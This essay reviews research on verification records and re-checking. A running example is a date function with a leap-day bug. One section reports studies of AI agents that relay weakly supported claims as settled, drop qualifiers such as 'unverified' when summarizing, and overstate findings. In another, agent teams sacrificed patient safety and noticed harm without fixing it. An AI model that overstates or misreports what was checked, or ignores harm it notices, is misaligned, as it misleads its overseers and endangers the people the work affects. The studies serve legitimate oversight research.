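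But people's accounts of how they review are also unreliable. Many participants in the eye-tracking experiment said they read AI-labeled code more thoroughly, but they had only looked at it for longer. Another 20 of the 32 said the label had not changed their approach, but they still tended to give the labeled passages or the prompt a brief extra look. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture and only 2% reported doing so.

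The survey also asked about human-written and AI-written changes side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to report a difference, although they could answer that there was none. Rahman and colleagues cite studies of code repositories that found many AI-written pull requests received no human review. The 61.1% is therefore better evidence of how many reviewers think AI-written code deserves a stricter standard than of how many apply one.

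### When somebody has already checked

A verification record could also reduce checking through social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested for this by asking 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half of them worked alone. The other half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. They knew their job was to double-check the boards and find anything the robot had missed.

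The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three rounds. In the fourth, it marked 19 and missed five. People who received the robot's results missed an average of 1.7 of those five, compared with 0.8 for people who worked alone, a statistically significant difference.

The participants did not seem careless. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could tell which parts each person had uncovered. Both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards, took their time, and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues conclude that people in the robot group probably paid less attention to what they uncovered. Similarly, a gate that requires a developer to open a file, or to spend five minutes on it, could record a full review even if the developer had checked little.

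A follow-up with human pairs, Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, had a milder result. Participants searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do when they read mammograms. Each of two experiments had about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks, they searched for significantly less time, but they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. When they could not see the marks, they showed no sign of reduced effort. In both experiments, the pairs together found more targets than people working alone.

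Earlier studies that Cymek reviews suggest that people check less carefully when the first reviewer is reliable. In one, people proofread a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer had been less reliable. In experiments on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors checked much less when they saw a reliable partner's results. The robot had also been right 72 times in a row before its first miss. A company whose verification records are nearly always correct may therefore get the weakest follow-up checks.

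A weaker second check can still be worth having if both checks look for the same errors. In Cymek's example, two inspectors who each find 70% of targets will find 91% between them if they work independently. If seeing the first inspector's result lowered the second's rate to 50%, the pair would still find 85%, more than one inspector alone.

When an artifact is reused at higher stakes, the first check may have had no chance of finding the error that now matters. The February check, for example, could not have found the leap-day error. Suppose a developer who sees no record has a 70% chance of finding it, and seeing "40 of 40 rows matched" lowers that chance to 50%. The first check does nothing to offset the 20-point loss. The inspection experiments show that a reassuring result can weaken the next check, but they understate the harm when the two checks need to cover different things.

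The experiments with hidden marks suggest a possible remedy, though none of them tested it. A tool could ask the insurance developer to list the dates the new service will receive, then show the dates the analyst tried in the February check, and reveal the result of the check last. This would give the developer a chance to notice that 29 February was missing before seeing the reassuring number.

### Varying both the check and the stakes

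None of these experiments varies both what a record shows about an earlier check and the stakes of the new use. The code-review experiments mostly vary who wrote the code. The inspection experiments vary whether somebody has checked before, but the boards and images keep the same purpose throughout. In the survey, about a dozen respondents for each kind of change chose the answer that their handling of uncertainty "varies substantially", and some of them gave reasons such as how critical the change was or how easily they could reverse it. This suggests that some reviewers consider stakes, though the evidence comes from very few people.

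The participants also had little at stake. Khojah and colleagues told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and the circuit-board inspectors earned course credit whether or not they missed a defect. A developer working on a real insurance service might be more careful, but might also face a deadline, which the laboratory tasks only partly imitated.

A larger gap is that none of these experiments measured whether people decide to check at all. Every experiment began by asking them to review or inspect something, but in an escalation, usually nobody asks the developer to check.

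The results may not carry over well to content credentials either. A code reviewer can run the program or trace a variable, but someone looking at a photograph online often has no comparable way to check it. A credential might still make that person more or less willing to believe or share the photograph, but that is different from doing a new check.

A direct experiment could use the date function. Researchers would leave it in a shared folder and ask developers to build a small feature, without mentioning a review. Half of the developers would need the function for an internal report and half for insurance cover. In each half, some would find the February record attached and others no record. The main outcome would be whether the developer tried 29 February, or any date outside the recorded range, before handing in the work.

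Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of developers would test the function anyway, and the record raised this to 50% when the function was for insurance cover but had no effect when it was for the report. Researchers would need about 170 developers in each of the four groups, or nearly 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the record's effect depends on the stakes. Each person could take part only once, because anyone who had already seen the leap-day error would know what to look for. Two more groups, who would see only the word "verified", would show whether that word alone does more harm than having no record, and would bring the total to about 1,000.

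## Experiments with AI systems that pass work along

The next user of the date function may be another AI system. Suppose the insurance developer gives the whole job to three AI agents. The first searches the company's code and reports what it finds, the second writes the service from that report, and the third reviews the service. The first agent opens the February record and passes on only the line "end_date.py: tested, returns contract end dates". That line is accurate, as are most statements AI systems make about their work, but the other two agents can't tell from it that nobody tested the function with 29 February.

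### Semantic laundering

A statement can gain credibility as it moves between agents even if nobody learns anything new about it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this semantic laundering. A weakly supported statement passes through a trusted interface, such as a tool call, and the system then treats it as an observation. They argue that only a new observation or a new, independently validated inference rule can strengthen the support for a statement, so passing it through a tool does not.

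The problem arises because agent software usually handles all tool results alike. Some tools observe the world, as a database query does, some make fixed calculations from observations, and others generate new statements, as a language model does. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, an agent calls a "risk expert" tool that is only a second language model, and the software stores its answer the same way as a database result.

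To test the argument on the date function, suppose the agent that builds the insurance service can call either of two tools:

| Tool | What it does | Result | New support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date expert | A second language model reads the code and gives an opinion | "Correct, adds one year" | None, by Romanchuk and Bondar's definition |
| Date test | A program runs the function on all 1,461 start dates in a four-year cycle and looks up each result in a calendar | "One result is not a real date" | 1,461 new results |

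Both answers reach the agent as tool results. If both models treat adding a year as adding one to the year number, the expert repeats the mistake, but the agent now appears to have a second source. Under the lowest-input rule, the expert's opinion could not have raised the function's integrity level. The record's method field should therefore show which kind of tool produced a result.

Romanchuk and Bondar go too far in treating a model's opinion as weak support no matter how good the model is. Suppose 3% of functions are faulty, and a reviewing model objects to 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Its approval then lowers the chance of a fault from 3% to about 1.4%, which is useful evidence, though not about errors that both models share. They also present a theorem that circular justification is inevitable, but it assumes that the software does not distinguish between kinds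 of tools. They support it with reasoning and sample code, not an experiment.

### Confidence laundering

An agent's uncertainty about a decision can also disappear when it passes work along. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. The agent may favor the first query strongly, with a probability of 95%, or narrowly, with 36% against 34% and 30%. It sends the first query in both cases, and the query's text doesn't show how close the choice was. Confidence laundering occurs when later agents trust such a decision too much because it arrives in a finished form.

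To measure the loss, Shi and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, questions that require facts from several sources. For each question, the model went through the same process 20 times: it wrote a web search query, read the results and answered. The researchers classed a question as low-uncertainty if the 20 answers mostly meant the same thing, and as high-uncertainty if the answers varied widely. They then tested how well a predictor could use what the model handed over to distinguish the two kinds of question. The table gives the chance that the predictor ranks a random high-uncertainty question above a random low-uncertainty one, so guessing would score 0.5.

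| What the predictor received | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer | 0.618 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 |

The internal data, which are the proposed remedy, preserved the most information. The description in words achieved about two-thirds of that improvement and is much easier to put in a record. Internal data can be obtained only with access to the model's workings, may not suit a different model, and cannot be read by people. Shi and colleagues also found that later models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal, but the study did not measure whether those models ran more checks.

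Uncertainty in this experiment measures how much the answers vary, not whether they are wrong. If an AI system wrote the date function 20 times and added one to the year every time, all 20 versions would fail on leap day. The measured uncertainty would still be zero, so even a perfect report of the system's confidence would not reveal the bug.

### Qualifications lost in summaries

When a model summarizes a text, it may leave out doubts that the text states. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, moving from the past to the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. The first two would turn "40 of 40 rows matched the ledger" into "the function matches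 the ledger", and the third would turn that into "use this function for end dates".

For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy often increased the number of broad conclusions. In a test on 100 medical abstracts, DeepSeek's summaries contained 26 more broad conclusions than the originals after a simple request, and 67 more after a request to avoid inaccuracies. The excess rose from 45 to 60 for ChatGPT-4o but fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

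Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones have a similar problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that write research reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and counter-evidence. An AI judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that were materially too strong was 23% to 32% for two versions of GPT-5.6, 45% to 60% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares depend on the AI judge's standards, but the differences between systems are large.

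Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 versions, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. It still had one of the lowest rates of overstatement, so failing to open sources can't be the main reason systems differ in how much they overstate. Similarly, an agent may cite the February record without ever having read its method field.

The model that reads a summary may add to the error. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including broad ones without qualifiers, higher than laypeople and experts did. An agent's long-term memory carries a similar risk because it condenses many sourced episodes into one unsourced summary. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), information about origin is usually lost first. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that ordinary summarizing and memory steps can drop the word "unverified" from a claim, and that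 later models then treat the claim as settled.

### How AI reviewers respond to disclosure

An AI reviewer may receive a full statement of who did and checked the work, and still do no checking itself. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and changed only the section on how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. The table shows how their average ratings, on a scale of 0 to 10, differed from their ratings of the same papers when that section said the authors had used no AI.

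| Stated use of AI | Stated checking by the authors | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | None | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Writing code | Reviewed and ran all the code | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Help with research | Reviewed and verified all AI-assisted work | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Research agent that planned and ran the experiments | Reviewed each step | −0.48 to +0.03 |
| Sole author | None | −4.12 to −0.22 |

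None of the changes in the first three rows was statistically significant. Three of the six reviewers significantly penalized the research agent, and all six penalized the AI author. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the authors' checking, because the amount of work done by AI also changes from row to row. Isolating it would require comparing two statements that differed only in the sentence about checking.

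The reviewers lowered their ratings without examining any code or data. Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers who have doubts should examine the work more closely, not lower its score for disclosing AI use.

Having to look at the paper first seems to reduce the bias against AI authors. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points for an AI author when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 when it had to write a review first. All the language models ran at a low reasoning setting, and most did almost no reasoning when they gave only a rating. More reasoning might weaken the bias or make the models pay more attention to the statement.

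### Diffusion of responsibility

Each agent in a team may leave a check to another agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

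Teams sacrificed patients' safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two other models.

An AI model then read the agents' transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, the gap fell to 18.4 points. It fell to 16.8 when they also adjusted for noticing harm, and to 3.9 when they added attempted fixes. Together, the three behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap. The largest drop came from adding attempted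 fixes, which suggests that many agents noticed a problem but didn't try to fix it. The evidence is correlational, and the model had been given each run's outcome before it read the transcripts.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better and raised the average score by 26.4 points over an ordinary team. A written safety specification, which the manager shared with every agent, raised the score by 15.2 points, and combining the two raised it by 31.8.

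The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have worked by making their individual choices more cautious. A verification record is also a document that everyone on a team can read, so this result is a reason to doubt that attaching one will prompt new checks unless someone has the job of acting on it. In the insurance project, the manager could make one agent responsible for the cover dates as a whole, including the functions the team copied from elsewhere.

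This evidence covers only Claude models and is weaker for a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Teams also did worse on that task, by 3 to 17 points, but the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

### Prose or a structured field

A team can tell the next agent about a check in a sentence, such as "tested on 40 rows, no February dates", or in a separate field that software can read. Each agent may reword the sentence when it summarizes, but software can copy the field unchanged. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists verification status among the fields that messages between agents should have, along with the sender, the cited evidence and the delegated task.

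*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested a structured record on claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five small open models in turn, or through the same model five times. Every model had to write a "verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence. In one condition the models passed on only text, and in the other they passed on a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history. The table shows how many claims kept their original meaning to the end.

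| Chain | Text only | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| Same model five times | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The record itself was less durable. When the same model handled every stage, 84% to 94% of outputs at each stage completely and correctly reproduced the record passed to them. With different models, the figure fell to 64.6% at one stage. If losses were permanent and independent, about 60% of records would survive all five stages with the same model. More could survive if losses tend to recur on the same claims. The models had to write out the record again at each stage. A program could copy it without error, but a model could still write "tested and correct" next to a field that reads "checked on 40 examples".

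The text-only chain started without any support status, so this experiment did not directly compare prose with structure. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) came closer. A model had to identify the items behind the second of two corrections in a long history. It succeeded in all 40 runs when given the result of a query to a structured log, but in only 0 to 7 of 40 when given an AI-written summary. When Salas put the complete query result into prose, the model again succeeded in all 40, so the advantage came from the complete information rather than the format. The query result was also about seven times as long as the longest type of summary.

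A structured field is still easier for a gate to use, since a program can compare two values without interpreting a sentence. Salas tested a gate that blocked a decision if a required kind of source was missing. In 12 runs with a missing source, the language model never asked to stop, but the gate stopped all 12. The gate also let through all 120 runs with complete sources. Salas had written both the rule and the examples used in these runs. On 30 sets of documents that other AI agents had prepared, the gate blocked all 23 incomplete sets but also all seven complete ones.

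A gate for the insurance service could fail in the same way. If it requires the intended use to read "cover end dates", and a tester who has checked all 1,461 start dates writes "policy expiry", the gate will reject the corrected function. Neither Cao and Dou nor Salas tested whether an agent that receives a structured status runs a new check, or whether higher stakes make it more likely to.

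## Field measurements: whether records survive and whether people act on them

When the insurance developer copies the date function, the February record may be gone, or the reporting team may never have written one. Experiments usually begin with a record in place, so they can't show how often records are missing. Researchers have instead counted records on public software registries, social media and news sites. Nearly all of these are signatures and origin records. Verification records are probably rarer, because running a check and describing it takes more work.

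### How many software packages have a record

The share of packages with a record depends heavily on which packages are counted. Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had signed provenance, a record of the build process that produced a release. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had attestations, depending on the registry.

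| | Santos-Grueiro | Solarin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registries behind the figures | npm | npm, PyPI (Python), crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems |
| Packages | About 110 popular and 115 random ones, each with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026 | All packages the researchers could list |
| Share with a record | 51.4% of popular and 25.9% of random packages | 2.0% to 6.6%, counting only the latest release |

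The requirement of four recent releases probably explains much of the gap. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, which covered five registries, about half of the popular candidates met that requirement, but only 14% of the random ones did. The lower figures include packages last updated before attestations were available. A developer choosing a well-known library can therefore expect a figure closer to 51%. A function that an AI agent wrote for one internal report is more like the obscure packages that lower the average.

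The first of the six conditions limits the effect of all the others. Suppose that 6.6% of artifacts had a verification record and that 30% of developers would test the date function anyway. Even if every record led to a new check, trigger reliability would rise only from 30% to about 35%. If 51.4% of artifacts had a record, it could reach 66%.

Older data suggest that a registry's rules affect signing rates more than publicity about attacks does. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of the files published in 2023 had a signature from their maintainer. The share was 97.1% on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, but 1.0% on Docker Hub, 0.2% on PyPI and 0.1% on Hugging Face, none of which required them. The study found no effect on signing from well-known attacks or from new government and industry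 standards.

But requiring signatures does not ensure that they work. About a quarter of Maven Central's 2023 signatures failed when the researchers checked them, as did about half of PyPI's and three-quarters of Hugging Face's. On Maven Central and PyPI, nearly all the failures involved the public key needed to check the signature. Some keys had expired, and others were missing or revoked. Docker Hub had no failures, because its signing tool does not let people upload a bad signature.

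Projects that start attaching records usually continue. Of 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples that had ever published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, 19 later published one without it (10.1%, 95% interval 6.6% to 15.2%). These packages came from several registries, including npm. One example outside that count is undici-types, a JavaScript package whose release 6.19.3 appeared in July 2024 without the provenance that earlier releases had. The same account published it, and several later releases also lacked provenance. The 10.1% does not include records lost when somebody copies a function out of a package, as the insurance developer did.

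### Whether a record makes a new check easier

An origin record should help an outsider rebuild a package from its source code and confirm that the result matches the published version. Solarin and colleagues tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages. Among npm packages without attestations, their program rebuilt 50.9%, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched, so it verified about 27% overall. Among those with attestations, it verified about 53%.

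Reading the attestations accounts for only 1.5 percentage points of this 26-point gap on npm. When the researchers had the program ignore them and look for the source code by other means, it still verified nearly as many of the attested packages. Using the attestations added 3.6 points on PyPI and 0.8 on crates.io, and made the result slightly worse on RubyGems. Most of the gap has another cause: projects that attach records mostly have build practices that make their packages easier to verify with or without them.

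The same problem would affect a study of verification records. If a company found that functions with records caused fewer failures, the reason might be that the teams that wrote the records were more careful. To isolate the effect of the records, the company would have to attach them to some functions and withhold them from comparable ones.

Solarin and colleagues also found that repeating a recorded process can be difficult. In a pilot, they reran the original release process for 105 npm and 105 crates.io packages. This worked better than the ordinary rebuild for four npm packages and one crates.io package. Even packages that were otherwise easy to reproduce failed to build in about nine out of ten attempts. In their main analysis, mismatches most often occurred because a build tool or component had changed version. For instance, the package tidesurf had been built with Cython 3.2.3, but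 the rebuild installed 3.2.6, which generated different files.

Some records also pointed to source code that differed slightly from what was published. An attestation can correctly identify the version of the code that started the release process, but if the process then changes the code before publishing it, someone who rebuilds from that version gets a different package.

The insurance developer may therefore need more than a link to the analyst's comparison script to repeat the February check. The record should also list the versions of the programming language and date library, since another library might interpret the dates differently.

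### Why firms sign software but seldom verify signatures

Companies sign the software they release much more consistently than they check signatures on the software they receive. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organizations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. All 18 said their organizations signed final products. Only three reported checking signatures on components from other suppliers, and two, both at the same organization, reported checking the build's signature before deployment. Yet ten of the 18 considered signing a strong guarantee of where software came from.

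The practitioners said they didn't verify signatures because open-source components seldom had them and because a valid signature from a stranger was little reason to trust the code. Some described signing as a formality before submitting a change. One had found no customers who verified the company's signatures. Another, whose team signed its code changes but didn't really verify the signatures, said that if somebody stopped signing, "I don't think much would really happen".

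Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* that when few packages are signed, projects with many components are hard to verify, and that when few users verify signatures, maintainers have less reason to sign.

The registry data also suggest that few people verify signatures. Among Maven Central files whose signing key eventually expired, 16.8% had signatures made after the expiry date. Those signatures were never valid, so anyone who verified one should have seen a warning.

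There were too few interviews to estimate an industry-wide rate. Many participants also worked on security products, so ordinary developers may verify even less. But the organizations did take precautions with components: they scanned them for known vulnerabilities, reviewed the code, rebuilt it from source or kept approved copies. Six participants described reviewing a component before signing it off for use. One team signed a report of the scans it had run and regularly relies on that report as a verification record.

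### Content credentials on social media and news sites

Media files often lose their records when uploaded. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

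Larger tests have counted the labels that platforms show. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran its first audit in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, run in September with more AI tools.

| Test | Uploads | Labeled as AI-generated |
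|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files, on four platforms | 36: Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

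Instagram's labeling rate rose from 14% to 82% between the last two tests, but the files came from different tools, and the September test used one new account. The figures are better evidence that labeling is inconsistent than of how fast it is improving.

A valid record can go unread because platforms read different metadata. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), Instagram appeared to read a standard photo field but not C2PA data, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but missed the more complex C2PA data from Google's tools.

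Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect. TikTok consistently added its own signal. Other platforms might use a record to label a post but pass on the file without it, so the next person to upload the file would start with less information.

Labels were also scarce where a false impression could do more harm. The researchers identified 43 deepfakes among 400 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", and only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. Labels were more common on posts found with terms such as "madewithai", perhaps because people who advertise their use of AI are more likely to disclose it and less likely to remove the metadata.

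IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found C2PA data in about 40 of 7,350 photographs (0.54%) from 477 news sites in November. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives an earlier figure of 15 of 6,845. Many of the photographs may never have had credentials, but only 9.9% had any of the older IPTC metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* attributes some losses to publishers and some to the networks that deliver images to readers, which can remove metadata automatically.

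### A gate that reacts to a weaker record

The package installer pnpm can act on a record automatically. Since November 2025, it has had an optional setting that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular and 997 recently updated npm packages with this setting on. It blocked 16 of the popular packages and 76 of the recently updated ones.

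One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In July 2023, a maintainer published it by hand to bring a security fix to an older version of the package. Newer versions already had provenance, so pnpm treated the fix as a possible takeover.

Users responded by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with the setting enabled, and 37.1% exempted at least one release. More than a fifth exempted semver 6.3.1 by its exact version. That is reasonable for a known false alarm, but the configuration files do not show whether anybody examined the release first. Exceptions can also be too broad, and 290 repositories exempted whole packages. Exempting all of axios to admit a legitimate release, 0.30.3, would also have admitted 0.30.4, which an attacker published.

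A stricter comparison would create many more alarms. Santos-Grueiro simulated a rule that alerts whenever the full signing identity changes, and it flagged 125 of 165 packages. The identity often includes a label for the particular release, so it can change with every release. Ignoring that label reduced the number to 23. Designers of a gate for verification records would also have to choose which differences should trigger an alert.

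The pnpm rule also missed most of the malicious releases in a reconstruction of 12 incidents. It flagged only 17 of 41 because many of the packages had no earlier evidence to compare against. A strict one-day wait before installing any new release would have blocked 36, since registries usually removed the malicious versions quickly. Waiting a day would not help with the date function, whose error could stay hidden until a policy starts on 29 February 2028.

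Sometimes the publisher repairs the record. In April 2026, the uuid project released a security fix by hand, and pnpm blocked it. Five days later, the project released the fix again through its automated process, and pnpm accepted it. The timing alone does not show that the block prompted the second release.

This gate responds only when the evidence changes, so a similar rule would not block the date function when only its use changes. In pnpm 10, an ordinary install also keeps a version already listed in the project's lockfile, even if the gate would now reject it. An installed component can therefore take on a more serious role without another check.

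### Retractions and dependency alerts

When a journal retracts a paper, the copies other scientists have already saved do not change, so a scientist who never sees the retraction notice can go on citing the paper. First-day copies of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts likewise do not change.

Software alerts can propose a fix directly to the person who has to act. For example, GitHub's Dependabot opens a pull request that replaces a vulnerable component with a fixed version. But a severity rating describes the flaw in general, not the harm it could do in a particular project.

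Whether people are responding to a retraction, a security alert or a rise in stakes, somebody has to connect old information with a later use. But retractions and alerts notify people of a fault, and they get no such notice when the stakes rise. Accepting an update is also easier than designing a new test, so a team that accepts every update might still not re-verify a function when its use changes.

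For the date function, a comparable tool would open a pull request that adds a test of all 1,461 start dates. Dependabot acts when a database lists a version as vulnerable. The new tool would have no such list of new uses, so the insurance team would have to report its new use itself.

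## Rules that force a new check when the use changes

If a rule blocked the date function until somebody checked it for its new use, the insurance developer would not have to notice or interpret the February record. Such rules exist for some software packages, aircraft and vehicles, and the European Union has adopted one for AI systems. The clearest example comes from cargo vet, Mozilla's tool for packages written in the programming language Rust, because the check it requires depends on where a project uses the package.

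### How cargo vet works

Rust programmers call packages crates and get most of them from a public registry, crates.io. A project can use cargo vet to check that someone it trusts has audited every crate it takes from there. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* describes the audit records, which are stored in a text file alongside the project's code. Each entry names a crate and a criterion, which is a label for what the auditor was looking for. It also gives either a version that the auditor examined in full, a difference between two versions, or a range of versions that failed. The auditor's name and notes are optional.

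Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines the two criteria that come with the tool. A crate is "safe-to-run" if a developer can compile, run and test it without unwelcome surprises, such as the crate reading unrelated files or connecting to untrusted servers. It is "safe-to-deploy" if it will not introduce a serious security vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. To certify a crate as safe-to-deploy, the auditor has to understand its "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler does not enforce some of Rust's memory protections, and its use of powerful functions such as file access. A crate that is safe-to-deploy also counts as safe-to-run.

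The criterion a crate must meet depends on its role in the project. By default, according to Mozilla's *Specifying Policies*, crates that become part of the product or help build it must be safe-to-deploy. Crates used only in development, such as testing tools, can be safe-to-run. Teams can change these defaults. If a project contains both a product and an internal tool, the team can require only safe-to-run for the crates the tool uses. An insurer could set different requirements for the insurance service and the weekly report in this way.

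Crates use other crates, so the requirement must apply to those as well. Mozilla's *The Cargo Vet Algorithm* explains that the program starts with the product and passes its requirement to each crate the product uses, then to the crates those use, and so on. A crate with several users receives all of their requirements. The program then looks for audits that cover the exact version in use. A full audit of that version is enough, as is a full audit of an earlier version combined with audits of every change since, provided each audit meets the required criterion.

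### A testing tool moves into the product

Suppose the insurance service is written in Rust, and its tests use a crate called date-table to generate contract dates. Date-table uses another crate, calendar-core. A colleague has audited both as safe-to-run. In November, the developer decides to use date-table in the service itself, to calculate when customers' cover ends.

1. Before the change, the project uses date-table only for testing. Both crates need to be safe-to-run, both have the right audit, and the check passes.

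2. The developer moves date-table from the list of development dependencies to the list of regular ones. This changes one line in the project's configuration. The two crates and their audit records stay exactly as they were.

3. The project runs cargo vet automatically on the proposed change. The service requires safe-to-deploy, and the program passes that requirement to date-table and from there to calendar-core.

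4. The program finds only safe-to-run audits, so the check fails for both crates and the project refuses the change. The error message names each crate, the missing criterion and the number of lines somebody would have to read.

5. An auditor reads both crates with the stricter criterion in mind and records them as safe-to-deploy. The tool asks the auditor to confirm that the audit really took place.

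6. The check runs again and passes.

If the auditor found a vulnerability during step 5, they could record a violation instead. Cargo vet would then reject the crate for the product even if another team member had exempted it from auditing.

Cargo vet responds to the new use because the developer can't move date-table into the product without editing a file that the program reads. The edit records the new use, and the program detects it and makes the comparison automatically. Cargo vet also recalculates every requirement each time it runs, whereas pnpm can skip a version that is already installed.

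But the new audit could easily miss a leap-day error. A crate that returns 29 February 2029 gives a wrong answer without necessarily creating a security vulnerability, and safe-to-deploy does not require a full review of the crate's logic. Teams can define their own criteria, such as Mozilla's example of "crypto-reviewed" for cryptographic code that designated experts have examined. The insurer could define "dates-reviewed" as a test of all 1,461 start dates in a four-year cycle and require it for crates that the insurance service uses, but somebody would have to think of that before the escalation.

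Fuchsia, Google's operating system project, uses a finer scale alongside the two standard criteria. Reviewers grade each crate from 0 to 4 by the risk that its unsafe code will make a program behave unpredictably. Most crates need a grade of 2 or lower, but those critical to the platform's security, such as cryptographic ones, need 1 or lower. The project can permit riskier crates if it records why. Reviewers apply the same standard to every crate, and the project that receives the record decides which grade is acceptable for each use.

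### Ways around the gate

In step 5, the developer could have exempted both crates instead of having them audited. When a team first sets up cargo vet, the program exempts every crate the project already uses, so the check initially passes without any audits. Mozilla expects teams to shorten their list of exemptions over time and advises them not to add to it often.

In a copy of Firefox's settings from April 2026, Mozilla still exempted about 100 crates, and all but four of the exemptions were for safe-to-deploy. Holley (2022), in *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet*, put the number of outside crates in Firefox at almost 400 when Mozilla announced the tool. The two counts are nearly four years apart, so they suggest only that roughly a quarter of the crates have an exemption. Some of those crates have been partly reviewed, because an auditor can examine the differences between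 an exempted version and a later one. The settings do not show how often a change of use led to an audit and how often to an exemption, so they cannot be used to estimate how reliably the rule triggers a new check.

A team can also lower the requirement. One ChromeOS configuration from Chromium requires safe-to-run and a custom criterion called "crypto-safe" in places, instead of the default safe-to-deploy, with the note "Using relaxed target criteria to help with migration." Firefox has better reasons for its exceptions. Its graphics component WebRender requires only safe-to-run versions of two networking crates, because developers use them in local debugging builds that never reach users. That is sensible as long as it remains true, but somebody declares the use by hand, so the declaration can go out of date, just as a verification record can. If a later change shipped those crates to users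 through WebRender, the exception would still apply and the check could still pass.

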